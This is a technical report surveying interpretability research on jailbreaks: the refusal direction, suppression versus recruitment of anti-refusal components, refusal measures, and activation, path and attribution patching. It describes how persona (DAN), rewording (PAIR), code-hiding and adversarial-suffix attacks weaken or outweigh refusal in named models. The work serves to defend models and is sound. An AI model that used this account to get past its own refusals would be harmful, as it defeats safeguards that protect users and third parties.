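# Locating jailbreak mechanisms by splitting anti-refusal circuits into subcircuits

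## What refusal, anti-refusal and a circuit are

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker can put the same request inside a role-play, reword it persuasively or append a string of odd characters. Finding which parts of the model changed the answer is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. A developer who knows which parts failed can retrain or reinforce them, and can check whether the next jailbreak works through the same ones.

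### The parts of a transformer

Most current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the stream and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens by weighing the earlier positions in the text and copying a mixture of their contents into the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

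Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream at any depth as a plain sum, the starting value plus the output of every component so far:

h = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Dividing credit among components would be very hard without this sum, but its terms show only direct contributions. Each component computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs, so a head can have a large effect through later components even when its own term is small. Finding these indirect contributions requires interventions.

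Heads and MLP layers are built into the model's architecture, but they are not always the most informative units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second network to re-express a model's activity as a combination of many directions, with only a few active at once. These directions are called learned features, and many of them match one recognisable concept. Below, "component" means a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature, depending on the study.

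### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the user's text, the last stretch the model processes before it starts to answer. For each layer and each of these positions they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

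r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate vector for every pair of layer and position. They kept the candidate that best induced and suppressed refusal on held-out instructions while changing little else in the model's behaviour. When they added this vector to the stream at its own layer, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests across the 13 models. Both effects would be unlikely if the direction merely correlated with refusal.

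The dot product of r with the stream gives one number for how far the model's state points toward refusal. Because the stream is a sum, so is that number:

r·h = r·h₀ + r·c₁ + r·c₂ + … + r·cₙ

Each term after the first belongs to one component, and is positive if that component writes toward refusal and negative if it writes against it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the same linearity in reverse. Its method takes the refusal direction in a middle layer and projects it through the weight matrices of earlier heads to estimate how much of it each head could have supplied.

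Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only structure in the model that does so, and it may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal. This applies to everything built on r, since a component with no effect along r may still affect refusal in another way.

The difference of means is also ambiguous. The model refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so the vector might represent harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions were close to those for refused harmful ones. At the last template token, a few tokens later, they were close to those for accepted harmless ones. This pattern held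 in all three models tested, two from the Llama family and one Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a causal test. They took harmless instructions and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", whereas pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first because a model would also use "No" to refuse, so it doesn't show whether the model still judged the request harmless or was declining.

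The angle between the two directions varies by layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found them most similar around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. A lost harm signal would therefore be hard to distinguish from a lost refusal signal in the middle of that model.

### Circuits, and a working definition of recruitment

A model's computation on a prompt forms a graph, with components as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. A circuit is the part of that graph that accounts for a chosen behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Barez and colleagues describe some methods that look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a whole dataset, and others that trace how features produced the output on one prompt. The two approaches can find different circuits for what seems to be the same behaviour. The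 choice of prompts also matters, because a circuit found on role-play jailbreaks may not be the one the model uses when the request is disguised as code. A subcircuit is a part of a circuit with its own role, trigger or causal effect. For example, heads that respond to a persona would form one subcircuit if they did a different job from the MLP layers that favour an agreeable opening word.

"Anti-refusal recruitment" is not an established term, so it needs a working definition. Write a(x) for a component's contribution to refusal on prompt x, positive if it makes refusal more likely. The measure may be the term in the sum above, or the change in refusal when an experimenter removes the component. An anti-refusal component is one whose a is negative. Now compare a plain request x with the same request inside a jailbreak, J(x):

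- Recruitment: the component works against refusal on J(x), and more strongly than it did on x.
- Suppression: the component supports refusal on x, and supports it less on J(x).

A component's contribution to refusal can change sign, supporting refusal on the plain request and opposing it under the jailbreak. The part of the change down to zero then counts as suppression and the rest as recruitment.

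A component can meet this definition without existing to defeat refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives an example from ordinary testing, with no attacker. Instructing a model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter lowers refusal, and part of the effect runs through the heads that pick the letter. Ablating those heads (removing their contribution) raised a proxy for the probability of refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers left it near its baseline. The increase was small, and smaller still in Qwen3-8B, but it shows that heads used to pick an answer can suppress refusal as a side effect.

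The literature has several names for components of this kind. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes "continuation heads" that compete with safety heads. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, describes components that reinforce affirmative responses, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls one head an "anti-refusal writer". In *Jailbreaks Overpower Refusal Rather Than Suppress It*, Agarwal (2026) uses "compliance features", a phrase she notes is her own. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) isolates attention heads whose removal cut compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved behaviour on benign prompts, and these could be called compliance heads.

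*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which studies reasoning models, describes a head that lowers the refusal score as "suppressing" refusal. This report calls that head an anti-refusal component and uses "suppression" for what a jailbreak does to refusal components.

These labels refer to different sets of components. Some studies classify components by what they write into the residual stream and others by the effect of removing them, and a component can pass one test but fail the other.

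The idea is older than the names. Before the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, an informal forum post reported that copying the outputs of a few attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat from a harmful request to harmless ones could make the model refuse them. A reader replied that there were presumably refusal-inhibiting heads as well, since some jailbreaks work. The reader inferred this from behaviour, without an experiment, and didn't consider that a jailbreak can also succeed by switching off the heads that support refusal, without any heads that inhibit it.

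### Three accounts of a successful jailbreak

A jailbroken model might comply because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, so nothing triggers refusal. It might detect the harm, but the components that should then produce refusal become less active. Or those components might be as active as before, or even more active, but be outweighed by anti-refusal components that the jailbreak has activated.

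He and colleagues found some evidence that jailbreaks can stop a model from recognising harm. They trained probes (simple classifiers on a model's activations) to separate harmful from safe prompts, then applied them to jailbreaks. Across seven jailbreak methods and five models, successful attacks moved harmful requests toward the safe side. It is less clear that this shows a failure to recognise harm, because models also refuse most of the harmful prompts in such a training set, so a probe can separate the two groups by detecting refusal. When He and colleagues translated the probe's direction into vocabulary, they got words of affirmation at one end and of refusal at the other, which suggests that the probe at least partly measures the decision to refuse. Chua and colleagues measured the harm and refusal signals separately and still found attacks that lower the harm signal, including PAIR,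 which has another model reword the request until it gets through, and an attack that hides the request in code.

Several kinds of measurement support the case for suppression. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd characters, keep the refusal direction from propagating to the tokens where the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that lower the refusal signal but leave the model's internal judgement of harm largely intact. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* identifies attention heads in early layers that attacks suppress, and safety heads in the middle layers that stay active even when the attack succeeds. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harm and refusal directions rise together, and average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This result also supports suppression,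 because reconnecting recognition to refusal would help little if neither signal survived an attack.

Recruitment has the weakest direct evidence. Agarwal tested 15 harmful requests, both plain and in one role-play wrapper, on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and separately totalled the influence of features that favour refusal and features that oppose it. At layer 12, the refusal total rose from about 20 on the plain request to about 30 under the successful jailbreak, while the opposing total rose from about 13 to about 43. The balance went from +7 to −13 even though the refusal features became more active. This is a personal blog post on a single model, and it measures influence on the word "I", which can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer.

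If the jailbreak had instead silenced the refusal features, taking 20 to 0 and leaving the opposing 13 unchanged, the balance would also have been −13, so a measure of only the net push toward refusal can't distinguish the two cases. This may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Chua and colleagues report that a jailbreak of the DAN family, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, suppresses the refusal direction, while Agarwal reports that refusal activity rises under a wrapper of the same family. Both could be right, because a projection onto the refusal direction is a net quantity, but the studies used different models and measures, and neither tested this explanation. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yeo and colleagues that is harder to reconcile, in which the features that mediate refusal lose activation under jailbreaks.

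The accounts are also compatible with one another. He et al. find that in the same attacks, the refusing components weaken, the affirmative ones strengthen and the representation drifts toward "safe". The shifts in components correlate with the drift. One change may also cause another. If an early head represents harm less clearly, later heads that depend on that signal will contribute less to refusal, even if nothing acts on them directly.

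Locating the components is meant to distinguish these cases, because each account predicts that a different repair will restore refusal. If recognition failed, restoring the early harm signal from the plain request should bring refusal back. If the harm signal is intact but the refusal-supporting components were suppressed, restoring their output should bring it back. If the jailbreak recruited anti-refusal components, refusal should return when those components are lowered to their level on the plain request and everything else is left as the jailbreak made it.

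## Choosing the prompts and the measure

Researchers look for the components behind a jailbreak by comparing a model's activity on different prompts. A jailbreak is usually much longer than the plain request, and it may also add a persona, specify a format or change the apparent subject. Some components will respond to those changes whether or not they affect refusal, so comparing only these two prompts mixes all the effects together.

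### Four prompts

A better design adds a benign request that keeps the topic, grammatical form and requested output of the harmful one but drops the harmful goal. The experimenter runs both requests plain and inside the same jailbreak, as Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did for role-play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal score comes out like this:

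| Request | Plain | Inside the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 1 |
| Benign | −3 | −4 |

Each comparison isolates something different:

- Harmful against benign, both plain (5 and −3): how strongly the model reacts to the harm when nothing disguises it.
- Harmful, plain against jailbroken (5 and 1): everything the jailbreak changed, including the effects of its length, tone and format.
- Benign, plain against jailbroken (−3 and −4): what the jailbreak's wording does to a request with no harm in it.
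- Harmful against benign, both jailbroken (1 and −4): how much of the reaction to harm is left inside the jailbreak.

The score fell by 4 on the harmful request and by 1 on the benign one, so 3 points of the fall are specific to the harmful request. The gap between the two scores shrank by the same 3 points, from 8 to 5.

The benign pair is more useful for labelling a component as harm-specific or general than for deciding whether to keep it. Subtracting the benign change from every component would remove those that merely follow the format, but it could also hide components that matter. A head that promotes an agreeable opening in response to a persona would do so on both the harmful and the benign request, so its contribution would cancel out even if it was what made the model comply with the harmful request. Such a head can still count as recruited, because recruitment, as defined above,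 doesn't require a component to respond to harm.

Benign prompts also help to explain jailbreaks that backfire. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and three gave fewer unsafe responses with them. Perhaps those models couldn't decode the disguised request, or recognised the jailbreak, or gave replies that the automated judge couldn't parse. The results don't distinguish these explanations, but testing a benign request in the same jailbreak wrapper would help, since a model that refuses that too is probably reacting to the wrapper.

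For jailbreaks that append odd characters, a random string is a useful control. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions, presenting each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The model's state stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction after the random suffix, but looked much like its state on harmless instructions after the adversarial suffix. The extra text alone can't explain that difference, although the experiment covers only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

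The harmful requests must be ones that the model refuses without a jailbreak, because otherwise the jailbreak has no refusal to remove. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, 11.08% of responses to plain harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. Researchers who tried to explain every unsafe response under attack could therefore spend much of their effort on requests that the model would have answered anyway.

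Filtering also overrepresents the attacks that work best on each model. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) kept only pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded, which left 225 test pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 438 for Gemma-3-27B. Failed jailbreaks are still worth keeping as a separate group, because if a component changes just as much when the jailbreak fails, that change can't by itself explain why other jailbreaks succeed.

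### Three measures of refusal

The cheapest measure is the gap between two scores for the first token of the reply:

gap = logit(refusing token) − logit(complying token)

The refusing token might be "I", as in "I cannot", and the complying token might be "Sure". Researchers can compute the measure from a single run of the model, without generating any text. It also varies smoothly with the model's internal activity, so researchers can use its gradient to estimate the effects of thousands of small changes at once.

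The measure fails when a refusal and a harmful answer begin the same way. Among the pairs that passed their filter, Kumar and Ahuja found that the plain and jailbroken replies shared a first word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). These cases were concentrated in a few attack methods, so the measure can be nearly useless for some methods even when the average is acceptable. In one example, the model opened with a refusal and then complied in a second part of the same reply. In another, the jailbreak dictated a numbered format, and the compliant reply began with the Roman numeral I, which matched the "I" that opened the refusal.

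The projection onto the refusal direction can also be measured before the model writes anything. It splits exactly into contributions from components, but it describes the model's internal state, which may not match its behaviour. Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B activate the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, so a study using only the projection could count them as refusals. The token position also matters. Chua and colleagues extracted a separate refusal direction from response tokens, and the model's activity along it was high while the model was writing harmful answers to DAN and PAIR prompts.

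Some studies report the cosine similarity between the stream and the refusal direction instead of the projection. The projection is safer for dividing credit among components. The cosine is the projection divided by the length of the stream, so it falls if other components make the stream longer, even when nothing has changed along the refusal direction.

The remaining option is to let the model write its full response, then label that response as refusal, harmful compliance or other. The "other" label covers answers that miss the point, cooperative replies with no useful content, and incoherent text. A crude scorer may count all of these as compliance. This is the only option that directly measures the outcome that matters, but it is slow. It is also coarse, because an intervention can move the model a long way toward refusal without changing the label.

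The labelling method also matters. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They acknowledged that this doesn't detect incoherence or harmful content, so they had a second model, Llama Guard 2, judge separately whether each response was safe. Awkward replies separate the methods:

| Reply | First-token gap | Refusal phrases | Judge reading the whole reply |
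|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then gives the help | Refusal | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Opens agreeably, then declines | Compliance | Refusal | Refusal |
| Agrees but gives nothing useful | Compliance | No refusal | Other |
| Condemns the act, then explains how to do it | Depends on the opening | Depends on the wording | Harmful compliance |

The row for replies that agree but give nothing useful covers a known source of inflated results. Maple and colleagues cite an argument from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, that a success-or-failure score overestimates an attack when the response doesn't refuse but offers little harmful information. Their own scheme gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most types of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response unsafe. A study of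 harmful compliance should concentrate on the score for practical help, because a reply can endorse an act without helping anyone do it. This score also records partial compliance, since general background that doesn't materially advance the act gets a 1.

Automated judges also make errors. Maple and colleagues tested theirs against human labels and found that it labeled 16.4% of unsafe responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses unsafe. Those rates can't hold for the benchmark's main results, because they would lead the judge to label at least 37.9% of responses unsafe whatever the models wrote, and the reported figure under attack was 18.65%. The error rates evidently depend on the responses being judged, so each study needs to check its judge on a sample of its own responses.

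The measures work best together. The first-token gap and the projection take little enough compute to search through hundreds of components, and generating full responses can then confirm the few that look important. Refusal and harmful compliance need to be counted separately at that stage, since an intervention that reduces harmful compliance without increasing refusal may only have made the model's output incoherent.

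### Telling suppression from recruitment

To find out which components moved the projection, take the terms of the sum given earlier, with the refusal direction scaled to length one (r̂). Component k's signed contribution on prompt x is the inner product of r̂ with its output at a chosen token:

aₖ(x) = r̂ · cₖ(x)

Arditi and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Here is an invented model with two heads that matter and two jailbreaks that work on it:

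| Prompt | Supporting head | Opposing head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Jailbreak A | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak B | 6 | −5 | 1 |

The total falls from 5 to 1 in both cases. Jailbreak A works by suppression, because the supporting head lost 4 points and the opposing head didn't change. Jailbreak B works by recruitment, because the supporting head didn't change and the opposing head gained 4 points of influence against refusal. Returning the supporting head to its plain level would restore the total to 5 in A but have no effect in B.

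Real components can also change sign, so the calculation needs a general form. Write a⁺ for the supporting part of a contribution (a itself if positive, otherwise zero) and a⁻ for the size of the opposing part (−a if a is negative, otherwise zero). Then for each component:

suppression = a⁺(x) − a⁺(J(x))

recruitment = a⁻(J(x)) − a⁻(x)

These two amounts add up to the component's fall, a(x) − a(J(x)). For example, a head that goes from 2 to −2 has a suppression of 2 and a recruitment of 2. Summed over all components, the two amounts equal the fall in the total, apart from any change in the stream's starting value.

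Either amount can be negative. In Agarwal's role-play example, the refusal and opposing totals both rose, so the same arithmetic gives a suppression of −10 and a recruitment of 30.

The result depends on the size of the units measured. If both heads in the table belonged to one attention layer and the experimenter measured only the layer, its contribution would fall from 5 to 1 under either jailbreak. Both jailbreaks would look like suppression, and the experimenter would miss the recruited head. Measuring individual heads avoids this mistake, although a single head can also combine several functions.

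The method for choosing components can have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues studied a jailbreak suffix using the eight heads that wrote most strongly toward refusal on plain harmful instructions, and found that the suffix greatly reduced their output. This is good evidence that the suffix suppresses those heads, but it is not evidence against recruitment, because the selection excluded heads that oppose refusal. Finding recruitment requires ranking components by how much they change under the jailbreak, including those whose contribution on the plain request is negative or near zero.

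These are still only direct contributions. The calculation also assumes that the projection predicts refusal in the case being studied, but successful PAIR prompts show that this isn't always true.

### Why attack types should not be pooled

Averaging over jailbreaks A and B would give 4 for the supporting head and −3 for the opposing head. That would look like a single mechanism that is half suppression and half recruitment, but neither jailbreak uses such a mechanism.

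Measurements on real attacks suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Chua and colleagues took successful prompts from three attack methods and measured the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at a template token after it. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, plain harmful requests activated both directions and benign requests activated neither. DAN prompts, which use a persona, kept the harm signal but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR prompts, which reword the request, activated the refusal direction but had a negative projection on the harm direction. CodeAttack prompts, which hide the request in code, suppressed both signals and clustered with benign prompts.

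If a researcher pooled equal numbers of DAN and PAIR prompts, both signals would have intermediate values, suggesting an attack that partly weakens each. The pooled result would also depend on which attacks succeeded. In tests by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, against 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text. With equal numbers of attempts, a pool of unsafe responses would contain more than twice as many from role-play and template attacks as from any of the other three.

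When a developer pools attacks to test a repair, a large average improvement can hide one attack that still works nearly as well as before, as Chua and colleagues' results show. They trained Llama to make its harm and refusal signals rise together, which cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts had moved toward the region of plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near the benign ones. According to Chua and colleagues, the training strengthens signals already present, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none.

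These signatures can also change with the model and the layer, so a comparison has to fix both as well as the attack. In Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack prompts again overlapped with benign ones, but DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high projections on both directions at the layer shown. Across all layers, however, Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's harm projection as negative in both models.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

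Kumar and Ahuja argue that the same attack strategy may work for requests about violence but not for requests about cyberattacks, and that researchers should explain each successful jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, looks for a small set of changes that makes the model refuse a given jailbreak.

LOCA first pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens because the two differ in length. At one layer, it then considers every combination of a token and a learned feature. For each, it estimates how much closer the model's first-token probabilities would come to those on the plain request if that feature took its plain value at that token. Here h is the stream at the token, v is the feature's direction, and D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

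estimated change in D = (gradient of D along v) × (v · h on the plain request − v · h on the jailbreak)

LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. It then recalculates every estimate before choosing again, because one change can alter the effect of another. The method did worse when Kumar and Ahuja ranked all the changes once at the start.

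LOCA restored the first token of the original refusal after an average of about six changes on Llama. On Gemma-3-27B, it took about nine, in layers from the middle of the network onward. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20. Because a matching first token isn't necessarily a refusal, Kumar and Ahuja also generated full responses for 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes and had an automated grader judge them. LOCA again did better than the other methods at every layer tested.

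One jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja examined seems to combine suppression and recruitment. It placed Llama in a fictional developer mode. At layer 11, restoring refusal took only two changes, which were raising a feature that responds to harmful requests and lowering one that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had weakened a harm-related concept and also made the request resemble ordinary programming help. At layer 3, restoring refusal took five changes, and these were harder to interpret. The last change, which restored refusal, strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature.

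The token positions are also less certain than they appear, because pairing the request tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. LOCA chooses one change at a time, so it can miss a smaller set of changes that work only in combination. A set that restores refusal also may not include everything the jailbreak altered. Kumar and Ahuja's results are therefore better evidence that a few changes are enough to repair a given response than that those changes fully explain why the jailbreak worked. A developer can still find out which explanations recur by explaining each jailbreak separately and then grouping those that need similar repairs.

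## Finding the attention heads and layers involved

LOCA can restore refusal by changing a few features in the residual stream, but it doesn't show which attention heads or MLP layers caused the loss of refusal. Researchers find these components by intervening on them directly. The simplest method replaces one component's output at a time and measures the change in refusal. Other methods follow single connections, estimate the effects of all connections at once, or train a mask that selects a whole circuit.

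### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. For a plain request x and its jailbroken version J(x), the steps are:

1. Run the model on x and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on J(x) and record a refusal measure M, such as the first-token gap.
3. Run it on J(x) again, but replace component k's output with the one saved from x, and let the later layers recompute.
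4. Repeat step 3 for every component of interest.

effectₖ = M(J(x), with cₖ taken from x) − M(J(x))

This effect includes everything the component does through later layers, unlike the component's own term in the sum. A positive effect means that the component's change under the jailbreak lowered refusal. The jailbreak may have suppressed a component that supports refusal or recruited one that opposes it. Removing the component from the jailbroken run helps to distinguish these cases, since refusal should rise if the component was opposing it and fall if the component was still supporting it.

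A full sweep takes one run per component, plus the two runs in steps 1 and 2. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, so the sweep takes 1,058 runs for each pair of prompts. Smaller units require far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with whole layers and moving to smaller units only where the layers matter.

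Patching is harder with jailbreaks because each patched token position needs a matching position in the other prompt, and the jailbreak is usually longer. The template tokens after the user's text are the same in both prompts, so they are the easiest place to patch.

The informal early study of Llama-2-7B-chat mentioned above used activation patching on 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object to be made. The experimenters measured the first-token gap between "Sorry" and "Sure". They expected a strong effect at the object's tokens in early layers and at the last token in late layers, and found both. They also found a strong effect at a template token after the object, in early and middle layers, and traced most of it to attention heads. When they copied the outputs of just six heads into a request for a pie recipe, the model offered to help but warned against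 harmful or illegal ingredients. When they doubled those outputs, it refused outright. The study located part of a refusal signal but didn't test any jailbreaks.

Arditi and colleagues also began by looking for a refusal circuit, using activation, path and attribution patching. They found its rough outlines but struggled to gain much insight from them, so they turned to directions in the residual stream. In hindsight, they thought this difficulty might be unsurprising, because safety training seems to adjust existing circuits more than it builds new ones. However, they were studying refusal in general, and patching may be better suited to the narrower task of explaining the difference between one request and its jailbroken version.

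### The direction of patching

The steps above put refusing activity into a jailbroken run, which tests whether a component can restore refusal. An experimenter can also put jailbreak activity into a refusing run, which tests whether a component's change is enough to break refusal. The two experiments can give different answers. Here is an invented jailbreak that weakens one head and recruits another:

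| Run | Supporting head | Opposing head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Jailbreak, supporting head restored | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Jailbreak, opposing head restored | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Plain request, supporting head from jailbreak | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Plain request, opposing head from jailbreak | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Suppose the model refuses whenever the total is above 1. Restoring either head then makes the model refuse in the jailbroken run, but putting just one head's jailbreak activity into the plain request's run doesn't stop the refusal. An experimenter who only put jailbreak activity into refusing runs, one head at a time, would conclude that neither head mattered. If the model instead refuses only when the total is above 4, jailbreak activity in either head stops the refusal, and restoring just one head doesn't bring it back.

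The totals don't have this problem. The supporting head is worth 3 points and the opposing head 2, whichever way the experimenter patches. The disagreement comes from turning the total into a yes-or-no answer. A graded measure of refusal reduces the disagreement but can't remove it completely, because a network's layers also respond unevenly to their inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to AND and OR gates. They use "denoising" for copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one and "noising" for the reverse. These terms are easy to misread in work on jailbreaks, because the "clean" run is the one that shows the behaviour under study. The clean run is therefore the plain request in a study of refusal and the jailbreak in a study of compliance.

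A developer who wants to repair the model needs to copy activations from runs where it refuses into jailbroken runs. A successful repair may not show where the jailbreak acted, because a late head's output on the plain request is computed from an intact harm signal. Copying that output into the jailbroken run therefore also carries over the work of earlier components. Patching a single component can also miss its role when another component does the same job.

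### What to put in a component's place

The replacement doesn't have to come from a matched prompt. Many studies use zero, or the component's average output over a dataset. Take the recruited head from the earlier example, which contributed −1 to refusal on the plain request and −5 under the jailbreak, and suppose that it contributes −2 on an average prompt. Counting only its direct contribution, the options give:

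| Replacement in the jailbroken run | New contribution | Rise in refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | −2 | 3 |
| Matched plain request | −1 | 4 |

Only the matched prompt gives the 4 points of recruitment. Zero ablation also removes the opposition the head already had on the plain request, and anything else the head does. It can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so a change in behaviour may only show that the model is damaged. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends zero ablation when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

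Mean ablation usually disturbs the model less, but the result depends on the dataset. If most of its prompts are harmful requests that the model refused, the average will contain some refusal activity.

Matched-prompt replacement cancels out whatever the two prompts share, so it can only find components that respond to their differences. This suits a search for recruitment, but the method still needs the benign controls described earlier.

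### Path patching

If patching shows that an early head lowers refusal, the head might write against refusal directly or weaken a later head that supports refusal. Activation patching can't distinguish these cases, because the change spreads to every later component. Path patching sends the change only to a chosen receiver.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the method, describes a procedure that takes four runs:

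1. Run the model on the prompt under study and save its activations.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt and save those too.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from step 2, holding every other attention head at its value from step 1. Save what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, to the value from step 3.

effect(sender → receiver) = M(prompt, with the receiver from step 3) − M(prompt)

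In path patching, the first two runs can be reused for every pair of components, and step 3 can be reused for every receiver of the same sender, but each pair needs its own final run. Llama-2-7B has 507,904 possible pairs of a head and another head in a later layer, so path patching is practical only for a shortlist. Step 3 also recomputes the MLP layers, so a path between two heads that appears direct may run through an MLP layer.

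Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to whole circuits. The researcher names the paths that are supposed to matter, and every other path gets its input from a contrasting prompt. If the named paths are the right ones, the output should barely change:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the other paths replaced) ÷ (average change with all paths replaced)

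One test of this used a standard account of how a two-layer model continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the effect, and a first round of additions raised the figure to 48.6%. This shows that a convincing account of a circuit can leave out most of the behaviour, even in a very small model. The proportion explained is an average, so it is best calculated separately for each type of jailbreak.

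### Edge attribution patching

An edge is a connection through which one component receives another's output. Llama-2-7B has about 1.6 million edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately (queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it copies). Patching them one at a time would take a separate run for each edge. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge.

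Write M(a) for the refusal measure as a function of one activation a, such as a component's output. Patching replaces a with a′, a change of δ = a′ − a. A Taylor expansion gives:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇M(a) contains the slope of M for a small change in each entry of a, and the Hessian H describes how those slopes themselves change. If M is nearly a straight line between a and a′, the later terms are small, which leaves:

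effect ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

A single backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives the gradient for every component at once. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They scored each edge by multiplying the difference in the activation it carries by the slope of the measure with respect to that activation, then kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores. A search for recruitment should also keep the signs, because edges that support refusal and edges that oppose it can have scores of the same size.

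### When the slope misleads

The approximation fails when the slope at the starting point doesn't predict the rest of the change well. Attention often causes this. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, and once one token has nearly all of it, small changes in the attention scores barely affect the weights. Suppose the attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and patching moves s from 6 to 0. The weight falls from about 1.00 to 0.50, but the slope at s = 6 predicts a fall of only 0.015. In the opposite direction, the slope at s = 0 predicts a rise of 1.5, three times the real one. The direction of patching therefore affects the size of the error as well as the question being tested.

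Kramár and colleagues found many components that attribution patching missed for this reason. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the network. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also found that estimates can be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises refusal by 10 points directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its real effect is 1 point. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at 9.9 points, gives a total of 0.1 and makes the component look irrelevant. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass, blocking a different layer's gradient each time, and average the absolute values of the scores.

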